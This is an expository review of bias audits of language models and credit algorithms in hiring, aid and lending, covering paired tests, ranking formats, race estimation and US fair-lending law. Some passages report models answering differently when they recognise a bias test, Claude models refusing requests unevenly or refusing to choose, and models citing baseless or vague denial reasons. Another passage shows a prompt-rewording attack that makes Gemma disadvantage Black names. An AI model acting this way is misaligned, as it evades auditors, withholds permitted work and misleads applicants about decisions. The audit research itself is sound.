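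Nghiem and colleagues identified the cases in which changing the name altered the tone of the fourth sentence unusually strongly. In 72–88% of them, running the same name twice also produced an unusually large change, compared with about 20% expected if the two were unrelated. So changing the name mostly affected summaries that were already unstable. Race still seems to have had some additional effect, because in seven of eight comparisons large changes were more common between names of different races than between names of the same race.

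Nghiem and colleagues regard the changes as a breach of counterfactual fairness, since an applicant's score depends on her name. The unstable cases may be better described as arbitrary. An applicant who would have passed on a second reading has a reason to complain whatever her race. Employers could find most of these cases without knowing anyone's race by running each résumé twice, and could then have a person review those with inconsistent results.

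### Audits that disagree

Some earlier audits found disadvantages for Black men. For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues built about 361,000 artificial résumés by drawing work experience, education and skills at random from 25,000 real ones, then gave each a Black or white, male or female name. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding, published in a journal in 2025, that a GPT model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. It also cites Gaebler and colleagues, who in 2024 found moderate race and gender disparities when language models assessed applicants for teaching jobs.

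Developers have since replaced the models tested, so these results are mainly useful as history. An and colleagues compared average scores across different résumés, so they couldn't tell whether a particular applicant's score would have changed with her name. Their finding for Black men is still a reason to test race and sex together as well as separately.

Models tested in the same way can also disagree. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o gave Asian applicants' résumés higher scores, especially for jobs in IT and business development, while Llama 3.3 70B marked them down the most. Results can also depend on the form of the question and on whether the model detects that it is being tested.

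The size of the gaps also depends on how much detail the prompt contains. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In simple tests, an instruction to avoid bias can be enough to remove racial and gender gaps. But when Karvonen and Marks added a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points despite the instructions against bias. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

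This result agrees with Gao and colleagues on the direction of the racial gap for recent models, but not on its size. Gao and colleagues' prompts named the employer but did not describe its culture or limit how many applicants to accept. Their largest racial gap, 3.01 points, may therefore understate the gap in a more selective process. A preference for Black applicants would still be disparate treatment as Kline and colleagues describe it.

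Karvonen and Marks also found a more reliable remedy than instructions. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to race or gender. The researchers located these patterns using a simple artificial data set and neutralised them while the model assessed each applicant. This usually reduced the gaps to less than one point, and always to less than 2.5, while largely preserving the model's performance. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so an employer that rents a closed model can't use it alone.

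### Interviews for women, higher salaries for men

A model can favour women in one hiring decision and men in another. Keita and colleagues gave each of 2,484 anonymous résumés twelve identities, one for each sex in six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a suitable salary. They prompted each model to answer as an ordinary recruiter and, separately, as a senior expert trained in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions. The difference ranged from $756 to $2,715, or 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's average.

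GPT-4o-mini appears in both this study and the one by Gao and colleagues. It was 1.85 points more likely to offer women a phone interview, but in the role of an ordinary recruiter it estimated salaries $899 higher for men. An employer that tested only the model's interview decisions could therefore miss the difference in its salary estimates.

The salary result reflects the résumés' wording as well as the names. The male versions included words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic", because Keita and colleagues wanted to imitate how people often describe men and women. To separate the two influences, they crossed names and wording in 300 of the résumés, so that some women had the typically male words and some men the typically female ones.

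With the words held fixed, a male name, title and pronouns raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate by $911 for Mistral, $1,171 for Llama and $1,208 for DeepSeek. GPT-4o-mini's estimate fell by $329, a difference that could be chance. In the senior role, only Llama's estimate rose significantly, by $1,731. The typically male words raised estimates in all eight combinations of model and role, by between $824 and $2,245, whoever the applicant was. (The researchers could not include GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had retired it.)

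The wording may therefore explain the whole salary gap for GPT-4o-mini. Whether that counts as sex discrimination depends on how one resolves the dispute over Clara's publications. A paired test that changes only the name leaves out the effect of wording, on the assumption that the choice of words is the applicant's own. Someone who believes that women learn to describe themselves less assertively, or that their referees describe them that way, would count that effect too.

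Differences between races varied more from model to model. For the ordinary recruiter, 19 of 30 racial comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5 and none for Llama. Besides names, the versions differed in the memberships they listed and sometimes in a language that an employer might value. When Keita and colleagues asked models to identify each applicant's group, the models correctly identified the Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab versions at least 98.5% of the time but the white versions only 8% of the time. For most of the remaining white versions, they answered that the group could not be determined. Some of the racial differences may therefore come from whether an applicant's background was obvious.

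### Résumés without names

An employer could apply a form of fairness through unawareness by deleting names from résumés before a model reads them. A test that swaps names would then find nothing, but the rest of the résumé may still reveal the applicant's identity. Young and Matthews cite a study of nine openly available models in which the prose of résumés still revealed demographic identity after the researchers removed identifying details. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examines the same problem in German résumés written by language models.

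Some clues to an applicant's race are easy to find. Keita and colleagues mention applicants who belong to a society for Black engineers, and note that some applicants remove or reword such entries to avoid discrimination. A tester can delete the society from one copy of a résumé and compare the results. But if the applicant ran the society's local branch, deleting the entry also removes evidence of leadership. For a fair comparison, the tester has to replace it with a post in another organisation, and someone has to judge whether the two posts are equally impressive.

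## The same applications rated, decided on and ranked

An employer can ask a language model to score applicants one at a time, accept or reject each one, or rank several. Bias that appears in one format may not appear in another. Rozado (2026) describes a study in which models favoured women when choosing between two résumés, but came close to parity when rating each résumé alone. Differences in format might explain why audits of similar models disagree.

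### A reversal in charitable aid

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. The appeals came from 75 handwritten templates, each used with names suggesting four racial groups and two sexes. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked sets of two, four or five appeals, and divided $10,000 among the appeals in each set.

In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 places below white ones, equivalent to dropping one place in about one ranking in fifteen. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places lower, a difference that could be chance, and Black claimants did about as well as white ones. Only Asian claimants therefore showed a clear reversal between the ratings and the rankings. All these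 effects are small compared with the effect of why the person needed help. On average, the models gave about $470 more to people whose need had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people whose need came from their own choice, such as quitting a job.

How the models divided money also depended on how obvious the comparison was. In an open group, the same appeal appeared under names associated with four races, and the typical model split the money equally every time. In a disguised group, each name came with a different hardship, and the typical model split the money equally only 2% of the time. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

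Lukk suggests that models may recognise the open comparison as a test and answer more carefully. Some of the increase may also be noise. The averages ignore which race each model favoured, so random differences raise them instead of cancelling out. A model that always splits the money equally produces no random differences.

### The test in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch more closely. They took twelve résumés, twelve credit files and twelve descriptions of emergency patients from *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026). Each application appeared under the same 40 names, five for each combination of race and sex.

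Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 40,726 requests in all. They rated single applications from 1 to 5 and gave a yes or no on whether to shortlist the applicant, approve the loan or escalate the patient to urgent care. They also ranked applications in groups of four. The ranking instructions allowed ties, an option Lukk's had not given.

The study used four kinds of ranking group, with 150 of each kind in each domain. The last three columns show how often the models tied the applications and how often they later described the request as a test for bias.

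| Ranking group | What differs between the four applications | Tied | Called a bias test, multiple choice | Called a bias test, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, race | Only the name, one for each race | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Open, irrelevant detail | A hobby or neighbourhood, with names from one race and sex | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised, race | Quality, with one name for each race | 0% | 70% | 2% |
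| Placebo | Quality, with names from one race and sex | 0% | 74% | 5% |

In the disguised groups, the researchers rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each of four levels of quality and in each place on the list. If a model ranks purely on quality, a white applicant may come first in one group because she has the strongest résumé, but every race will have an average rank of 2.5 over the full set. A lasting gap between these averages would suggest that the names mattered.

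For the placebo groups, the researchers use the same rotation but assign the names to made-up groups instead of races. Any gap between these groups must come from chance or a flaw in the design, so it gives an idea of how large a gap can appear when race has no effect.

### No reversal, but perhaps a small advantage in ratings

Before collecting any data, Vohra and Ravikiran chose as their main test whether the hiring gap between Black and white applicants changed direction between rating and ranking. The difference between the two formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +0.17.

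They also planned 36 comparisons, which set Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones, and women against men, in each domain and format. About two of the 36 should look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so the researchers applied a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. After the correction, none of the 36 differences was statistically significant.

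In the yes-or-no hiring test, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the rate for Black applicants was 0.2 percentage points lower than for white applicants (−0.5 to +0.2). The five models made 600 decisions for each race, so the gap is about one decision. The narrow interval suggests that names rarely changed a decision in either direction. However, few of the twelve résumés may have been close enough to the cut-off for a name to matter.

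The ratings leave more room for doubt.

| Setting | Black–white gap, rating points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aid, Lukk | +0.090 | +0.05 to +0.14 |
| Aid, repeated by Vohra and Ravikiran | +0.193 | −0.133 to +0.544 |
| Hiring | +0.047 | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Lending | +0.045 | +0.016 to +0.074 |
| Triage | +0.003 | −0.015 to +0.021 |

On its own, the lending result would occur by chance about one time in 400. It did not survive the correction, which required the strongest of the 36 results to be rarer than one in 720. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that a small, consistent advantage for Black applicants would fit the ratings. It would also fit the résumé audits in which recent models favoured Black names.

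Morla and colleagues had found something similar in tests of individual applications. In all four of their hiring tests with significant results, applications with names suggesting white men scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. They found no significant effect in lending or triage. The advantage may also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. When Vohra and Ravikiran let two models do so, the Black–white gap in the models' hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

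### How much the null result rules out

A study may find no effect because none exists or because the study is too small to detect it. One way to tell is to calculate the smallest effect the study could reliably detect. This is usually defined as the effect that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 standard errors. For the hiring rankings, the standard error was 0.090 places, so the smallest reliably detectable gap was about 0.25 places, almost four times the penalty Lukk had reported.

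Vohra and Ravikiran therefore added 600 disguised hiring groups to the original 150, and the smallest detectable gap fell to 0.074. They disclosed that they decided to do this after seeing the first result. Part of the improvement came from a change in the statistical model, which by itself narrowed the margin of error for the original 150 groups from about ±0.18 places to ±0.11.

As another check, the researchers planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to see whether the analysis would recover them. The estimates were 0.48 for a planted disparity of 0.50, 0.19 for 0.25, 0.08 for 0.10 and 0.03 for 0.05. The intervals for the two smallest included zero, so the check gives little assurance about effects as small as the ones in dispute. It also tests only the analysis, and can't establish whether the models inferred race from the names.

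The strongest evidence comes from an equivalence test, in which the researcher chooses a margin in advance and checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than that. Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin for rankings at Lukk's 0.067 places, so the test succeeds if the whole 90% interval lies between −0.067 and +0.067. In the enlarged hiring sample, the Black–white gap was +0.008 places with a standard error of 0.027, which gives an interval from −0.036 to +0.052, within the margin.

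This rules out a ranking penalty of the published size for Black applicants in hiring, at least for these models and résumés. In lending and triage, the smallest gaps the study could detect were 0.13 and 0.23 places, so it could have missed a penalty of 0.067 in either.

The equivalence test in hiring compares Black applicants with white ones, whereas Lukk's 0.067 was a penalty for Asian claimants. For Asian applicants in hiring, the difference between rating and ranking was −0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.29 to +0.24. A reversal as large as Lukk's would be about +0.1 on this scale, well inside the interval. The study therefore found no sign of the reversal for Asian applicants but did not rule it out.

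Vohra and Ravikiran also gave their five models Lukk's own appeals. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 places below white ones, almost exactly the published gap, but the interval ran from −0.173 to +0.044. The researchers suspect that something in the aid materials produces the reversal, or that forcing models to rank without ties contributes to it.

Forcing seems unlikely to explain much. Some models had returned ties anyway, and when Lukk included those answers, the Asian penalty changed only from 0.067 to 0.065. Vohra and Ravikiran recalculated the penalty from Lukk's data and got 0.075 in disguised groups and 0.050 in open ones. If forcing were the cause, the penalty would probably be larger in the open groups, where the appeals are identical and ties are most justified.

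### Why a tie proves little

The models tied the applications in every open racial group, possibly because they recognised a test for bias and suppressed their preferences. To investigate, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request was for. When "a test of fairness or demographic bias" was one of five options, the models always chose it for the open racial groups. When they answered in their own words, they described 89% of these requests that way.

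However, the models also tied every group that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they labelled those groups bias tests just as often. They may have tied the applications because they recognised a possible test, or because the applications were equally good and the instructions allowed ties. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because otherwise identical applications and a recognisable test always occurred together.

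This also weakens Lukk's argument that equal splitting is specific to comparisons of race and sex. Lukk found that models rarely split the money equally when openly matched appeals differed in the cause of the need. But a donor may well care whether someone lost a job or quit. *FairFund-Bench* had no comparison based on a detail few donors would care about, such as a hobby.

A tie is, in a sense, the right answer, and a model that ranks all four names equally passes the paired test. But employers rarely receive four résumés that differ only in the name, and the tie doesn't show how the model would treat those names on applications that differ in other ways.

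The multiple-choice question was unreliable. The models chose the bias test for 74% of the placebo groups, which contain no comparison between races or sexes, but described only 5% of them that way in their own words. Offering the answer seems to have prompted the models to choose it. The open question is probably more reliable, and in answering it the models described only 2% of the disguised racial groups as bias tests, which suggests that the disguise worked.

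### Effects of the list and the instructions

Being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 places in the disguised rankings, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic gap in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The interval for the difference between these effects includes zero, so position mattered about as much as any demographic cue, but not clearly more. Rotating the list prevents this effect from creating a false racial gap in the averages, but it doesn't help an applicant who is fourth on the only list an employer submits.

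Position matters more when a model has to choose between nearly identical applications. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) asked nine openly available models to compare pairs of résumés. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine tied at least 94% of pairs. When they prohibited ties, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. In comparisons with an Anglo applicant, forced choices produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would normally look like severe discrimination, but the disparity disappeared when ties were allowed.

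Vohra and Ravikiran found a different kind of false alarm in their own work. A flaw in how they assigned names gave the two racial groups different résumés, whose scores already differed by 0.43 points under the original hiring instructions. Under one reworded version, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 points and those with white names 3.43, which looked like a large racial gap created by the new wording. When the researchers compared the same résumés, the effect of the new wording on the racial gap was about −0.01.

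### What a sound audit needs

Vohra and Ravikiran recommend testing several question formats, planting a known disparity, and checking that the applications are equally strong across groups in every part of the study. Their results suggest that at least one planted disparity should be as small as the effect under investigation.

An audit also needs to account properly for noise. Morla and colleagues proved that, if the noise is normally distributed, the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups will be about 2.25 times the difference between two repeated runs, even if the model ignores race and sex. In an early draft, they mistook a ratio of about 2.4 for substantial disparity.

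Using several formats matters most when a buyer wants to compare models. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, applied ten audit methods to ten models. Eight methods detected gender bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no more than chance would predict. Models tended to favour women when they had to choose between equally qualified candidates, but the personas they wrote freely leaned towards male stereotypes. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between candidates. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately, because counting them as unbiased would reward a model for not answering.

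Names are also only one kind of cue. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) used subtle cultural markers in anonymised résumés. Models placed résumés with Indian and Malay associations lower, both when comparing résumés directly and when scoring them, so an audit that finds no effect from names doesn't rule out an effect from other cues.

Later work supports the warning about order. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested twelve models in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, which cites Vohra and Ravikiran. Most of the models were built to choose among fixed options instead of writing text. Swapping two options changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model, and the researchers recommend varying the order in every audit.

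Nobody appears to have repeated Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment. If the results vary as much as they did in the original, a replication would need roughly 600 disguised groups in lending and 1,800 in triage, instead of 150 in each, to reliably detect a gap of 0.067 places.

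## Loan models that are never shown race

Swapping names tests a model only if the name is one of its inputs, and most credit models use financial fields instead. US mortgage lenders must record applicants' race so that regulators can examine their decisions, but they may not use it in deciding. Other US lenders generally may not ask about race, so an auditor of car loans or credit cards has no race field to change and doesn't know which group each applicant belongs to. The auditor can still estimate each applicant's race, compare applicants with similar finances, and search the model's inputs for proxies for race.

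### Estimating race from a name and an address

The usual method of estimating race in US lending, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on the racial make-up of people with each surname and the share of each racial group living in each small area. Suppose that 40% of people with Mara's surname are Black and 60% are white. In the opening example, 90% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants live in postcode 101, so living there multiplies the odds that she is Black by nine, from 40:60 to 360:60, which is a probability of 86%. If she lived in postcode 202, the probability would be 7%.

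The calculation assumes that, within each race, surnames are unrelated to where people live. It also assumes that a bank's applicants resemble the census population, which may be wrong if only the better-off residents of an area apply. Surnames are also a weak way to distinguish Black from white Americans, because the two groups share many of them.

Turning the probabilities into approval rates introduces further errors. The auditor can count Mara as 86% of a Black applicant and 14% of a white one, or label her Black. The table applies both methods to the 1,000 applicants from the opening example. It uses only their postcodes, so everyone in 101 has a 90% probability of being Black and everyone in 202 has a 10% probability.

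| Rule | True white–Black approval gap | Estimate from probabilities | Estimate from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which penalises Black applicants | 100 points | 64 points | 80 points |
| B, which penalises postcode 101 | 80 points | 80 points | 100 points |

The probabilities give the right answer for Rule B because its decisions are unrelated to race among people in the same postcode. Under Rule A, only white people in 101 get loans, yet the calculation counts 90% of those loans as going to Black applicants. The method therefore understates the gap under Rule A, which discriminates openly. Labelling treats the 50 Black residents of 202 as white and the 50 white residents of 101 as Black, which exaggerates the gap under Rule B.

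### Comparing applicants with similar finances

In 2023, US lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase mortgages and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants, according to *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). Even if these figures are accurate, the gap may reflect differences in applicants' finances. An auditor would normally use regression to compare applicants with the same credit score, income, debts and loan size, and see how much of the gap remains.

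The working paper *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* reports that such factors explained most of the racial gaps in denials, leaving a gap of one or two percentage points. The researchers also had the recommendations of the government's automated underwriting systems, which don't use race. These showed that lenders saw risks missing from the researchers' data, and those risks explained at least some of the remaining gap.

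Suppose that, among applicants with the same score and income, 30% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants have a large debt that the auditor can't see. If a bank rejects exactly those people, the auditor will find a ten-point racial gap in rejection rates, even though the bank responded only to the debt.

Adding more controls can produce the opposite error. If the auditor of Rule B compares only people in the same postcode, the 80-point gap disappears, because the bank rejects everyone in 101 and approves everyone in 202, whatever their race. She has to decide beforehand whether postcode is a legitimate reason for a different decision. Dwork and colleagues wanted a regulator to write that judgement into the similarity metric.

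Even a legitimate control, such as a credit score, may not measure the same thing for everyone. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found that a widely used credit score predicted later default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants, mainly because their credit files contain less information. A reliable borrower may score 640 because nobody recorded her payments. The regression would match her with someone whose 640 reflects missed payments, so treating the two equally would appear fair.

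### The Apple Card complaint

One of the best-known complaints against a credit algorithm involved a dispute about who counts as similar. Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019, and the bank decided who got credit and how much. That November, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own property in common. Customer service staff could not explain the difference to him. One of Apple's co-founders replied that he, too, had received far better terms than his wife.

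The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated the complaints and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Its staff reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed complainants and ran a regression on underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints. The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact. The bank explained its decision on each person who had complained to the department, citing factors such as credit score, debts, income and missed payments.

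Lenders assess each person's borrowing separately, so two people who share every bank account can have very different credit files. Among the couples who had assumed that shared finances entitled them to equal terms, some had only one spouse's name on the mortgage. In others, one spouse had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. Lenders treat a longer and more varied record of repayment as evidence about future repayment. Using a spouse's card as an authorised user may add little to that record, because the user generally isn't liable for the debt. The application invited people to include a spouse's income, so the difference in terms didn't come from ignoring the household's money.

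The couples and the bank used different similarity metrics. The couples looked at household wealth, which put husband and wife at distance zero, while the bank looked at individual credit history, on which they could be far apart. A paired test would have compared the wife with a man who had an identical credit file. The bank's model did not consider sex, so it would have given him the same credit limit as her.

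That answer does not settle Clara's question. If couples more often put the mortgage in the husband's name, sex affects their credit histories, and a regression that controls for credit history hides that effect. The department accepted that lawful credit scores can reflect past discrimination, and wrote that its finding did not disprove unequal access to credit in general.

Outsiders can't judge how small a gap the regression could have detected, because the department published no estimate or margin of error and did not explain how it had identified applicants' sex. Within days of the complaints, the bank also reviewed the two women's files and raised their limits to match their husbands'. It may have been responding to the publicity, but it evidently considered the higher limits acceptable, which somewhat weakens its case. The bank's clearest failing was in communication. Federal law required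 it to explain a refusal but not a low limit, and at first it made customers wait six months to appeal.

For some applicants with little or no credit history, Goldman Sachs also tried considering which Apple devices they had bought and how they paid, data that an auditor would want to check for proxies. Those it approved got a limit of at most $2,500. The bank ended the programme because the data did not improve its predictions, and the department found no violations in the programme.

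### Proxies and more flexible models

An auditor can search for proxies by training a second model to predict race, recorded or estimated, from the credit model's inputs. She then removes or replaces the inputs that best predict race and checks how the credit model's accuracy and the gap between groups change. The results are hard to interpret because an input such as income predicts both race and repayment, and the credit model may be using it for either.

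In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two uses in data on 9.4 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013. They predicted which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within three years, using a logit, which adds up weighted features, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can find more complicated patterns. The random forest was more accurate, but it lowered predicted risk for a smaller share of Black and Hispanic borrowers than of white and Asian borrowers, compared with the logit. Lenders that adopted it would therefore probably widen the gaps between groups.

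This could happen even if the new model didn't infer anyone's race. Suppose a feature x takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and borrowers at either extreme default 4% of the time, while the rest default 1% of the time. A straight line can't fit a risk that falls and then rises, so a simple model predicts 2.5% for everyone. Suppose also that there are two groups of equal size, and 80% of the first but only 20% of the second have extreme values. A flexible model correctly predicts each borrower's risk from x, so its average prediction is 3.4% for the first group and 1.6% for the second.

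But the same kind of gap could come from inferring group membership. Suppose x has no bearing on default, and members of one group default more often for some reason missing from the data. A flexible model would still learn to penalise extreme values of x, because they are a sign of belonging to that group. Fuster and colleagues call this triangulation.

To find out which explanation fitted, they improved the logit in two steps, which they call a thought experiment in a summary for VoxEU. They first added the borrower's race as an input, then replaced the logit with a random forest that also used race. If the random forest's advantage came mostly from inferring race, the first step would have captured most of the total improvement. It captured 2% to 8%, depending on the measure of accuracy, and the rest came from the random forest's flexibility.

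Fuster and colleagues note that the order of the steps affects the numbers, though not their conclusion. In the example where x determines risk, group has no effect of its own, yet it would explain 36% of the variation in risk if added first and none if added last. Starting with race can therefore make inference look more important than it is, which strengthens the case that it was a minor factor here.

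Still, the percentages are shares of the gain in accuracy, and the racial gap need not divide in the same way. The models also used standard mortgage data, such as income, loan size and credit score. A model with someone's purchases or browsing history might infer race much more easily. For mortgages like these, though, removing every proxy would probably leave most of the extra disparity, so anyone who wants to reduce it has to object to the gap itself rather than to the use of proxies.

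### A language model as the underwriter

A language model's prompt can include race, so a tester can return to the ordinary paired test. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and what interest rate from 3% to 10% to offer.

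The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants with the same application, which is roughly the effect of lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. It also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Both gaps were larger for people with poor credit. At a score of 654, a Black borrower would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years on an average loan.

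The researchers also replaced the stated race with weaker cues, such as a name or a city, and tried adding an instruction to "use no bias".

| Prompt | Black–white approval gap | Interest rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | −8.5 points | +0.35 points |
| Race stated, with "use no bias" | No clear gap | +0.14 points |
| Distinctive name | −1.3 points | +0.10 points |
| City with the state's largest or smallest Black share | No clear gap | +0.06 points |

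An instruction to comply with fair lending law worked less well, cutting the approval gap by about 70% and the rate gap by 30%. The results for names and cities are closer to what might happen at a bank, since few lenders would type an applicant's race into a prompt.

Another test used 1,000 real loans and the borrowers' actual credit scores. When the prompt left out race, GPT-4 Turbo suggested higher rates for Black borrowers on average, but the gap shrank to 0.06 points, with a margin of error of about 0.10, once Bowen and colleagues accounted for credit score, debt and the size of the loan relative to the property. When the prompt included race, the adjusted gap was 0.43 points. The model apparently did little to infer race from the finances, but it used race when the prompt included it. The lenders' own adjusted rates showed no clear racial gap, and neither did the borrowers' delinquency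 rates, so the higher rates the model suggested for Black borrowers had no obvious commercial justification.

All eight models in the wider study suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which seemed the most cautious, answered nearly every request about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant. Among the requests it answered, its approval rate was still 9.8 percentage points lower for Black applicants. These results are dated, because the models are all from April 2024 or earlier.

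### Newer models, names and neighbourhoods

More recent models do better when the cue to race is a name. In the 2026 tests of several question formats, five current models showed no racial gap in lending that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found a similar result for openly available models. They built 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with Black and white names and gave them mainly to Google's Gemma 3, which showed no racial gap in approvals or in its confidence.

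The researchers then looked inside the model and found that the numbers representing an application differed according to the race suggested by the name. This difference grew through most of the model's layers. By multiplying the average difference and adding it back at a sensitive layer, they could reverse almost all of the affected decisions. In Gemma, pushing white applicants' files towards the Black pattern changed many more decisions than the opposite push, while a model from the Qwen family showed the reverse.

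This is weaker evidence of hidden bias than it sounds, because the smallest push was five times the average difference between names and the largest was 40 times. Without amplification, the difference did not produce a gap in approvals. But Tripathy and Buckmann found that another language model could reword the prompt, without openly asking for bias, until Gemma disadvantaged Black names. Retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's parameters had a similar effect. A lender that customises a model after testing it should test it again.

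Neighbourhood cues gave much less reassuring results in November 2026. Agarwal and colleagues started with real mortgage applications that lenders had denied in 2023, all from neighbourhoods that were mostly Black or Hispanic or had many Asian residents. They copied each application into a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan area, making 8,373 pairs. The applicant's finances stayed the same. The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents in the neighbourhood but not the applicant's race.

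Llama-3.1-8B denied the minority-neighbourhood version more often in all 15 combinations of state and group, by 12 percentage points on average. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where it denied 54.7% of the minority-neighbourhood originals and 34.0% of the copies. The average gap was 8.8 points for a version of Llama-3.1-8B adapted for finance and 4.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral-7B had almost no gap.

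Llama-3.1-8B was also among the models on which Tripathy and Buckmann repeated their main results, so the same model can pass a test of names and fail a test of neighbourhoods. The neighbourhood prompts left out the credit score that the name prompts included, which gave the model less information and may have inflated the gaps. All four models in the neighbourhood study were small, and three hadn't been trained on the prompt format used, so the largest commercial models may respond differently.

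Instructions against bias were unreliable here. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but asking it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A general instruction to obey credit law raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8. The fact that an instruction worked on GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 doesn't show how it will affect another model.

The models also had to choose reasons for each denial from a standard list, and some of the reasons had no basis in the application. The finance model cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained none. Mistral looked fair on decisions alone, but in pairs where it denied both versions, it gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of denials for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 7.7% for their white counterparts. An applicant who is given "other" as a reason can't tell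 what to improve.

### What credit law asks of these tests

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the specific, principal reasons. Agarwal and colleagues argue that giving "other" as a reason without explanation comes close to breaching this rule, whatever the applicant's race.

Paired tests mainly help detect disparate treatment, while regressions and estimates of race mainly help detect disparate impact. For nearly 50 years, federal regulators accepted both kinds of claim under the Act. The CFPB reversed that position in its final rule of 22 April 2026 (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). Most of the roughly 64,500 comments had opposed the proposal. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

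The agency argues mainly from the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. It says that phrase does not refer to the effects of an action (KPMG, 2026). It also contrasted the Act with other anti-discrimination laws whose wording does provide for disparate impact (WBK, *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*). The law firm Winthrop (2026) notes the agency's further point that the Supreme Court has never held that disparate-impact claims are available under every anti-discrimination law. The rule also carries out executive orders on fair lending. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the agency's reading.

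The new text requires proof of intent for proxy claims, which is hard to provide when a model learns to penalise certain neighbourhoods, because the lender may not have known. If a bank read an audit like the one on Llama and kept using the model unchanged, it would find it harder to deny intent, though a court might still want evidence of purpose as well as knowledge. The rule may therefore discourage lenders from auditing their models.

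The plaintiffs in the suit of 29 October 2026 are the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations. Rouzer reports that they filed in federal court in Massachusetts and argue that the agency has removed or narrowed three long-standing protections and undermined equal access to credit. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them with the Legal Defense Fund, argues that the rule cripples enforcement against practices such as redlining, makes it easier to discourage potential applicants, and practically ends the special programmes that for-profit lenders run for underserved groups.

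Some states are keeping the broader standard. New York's regulator tested the Apple Card for disparate impact under both state and federal law, and New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids.

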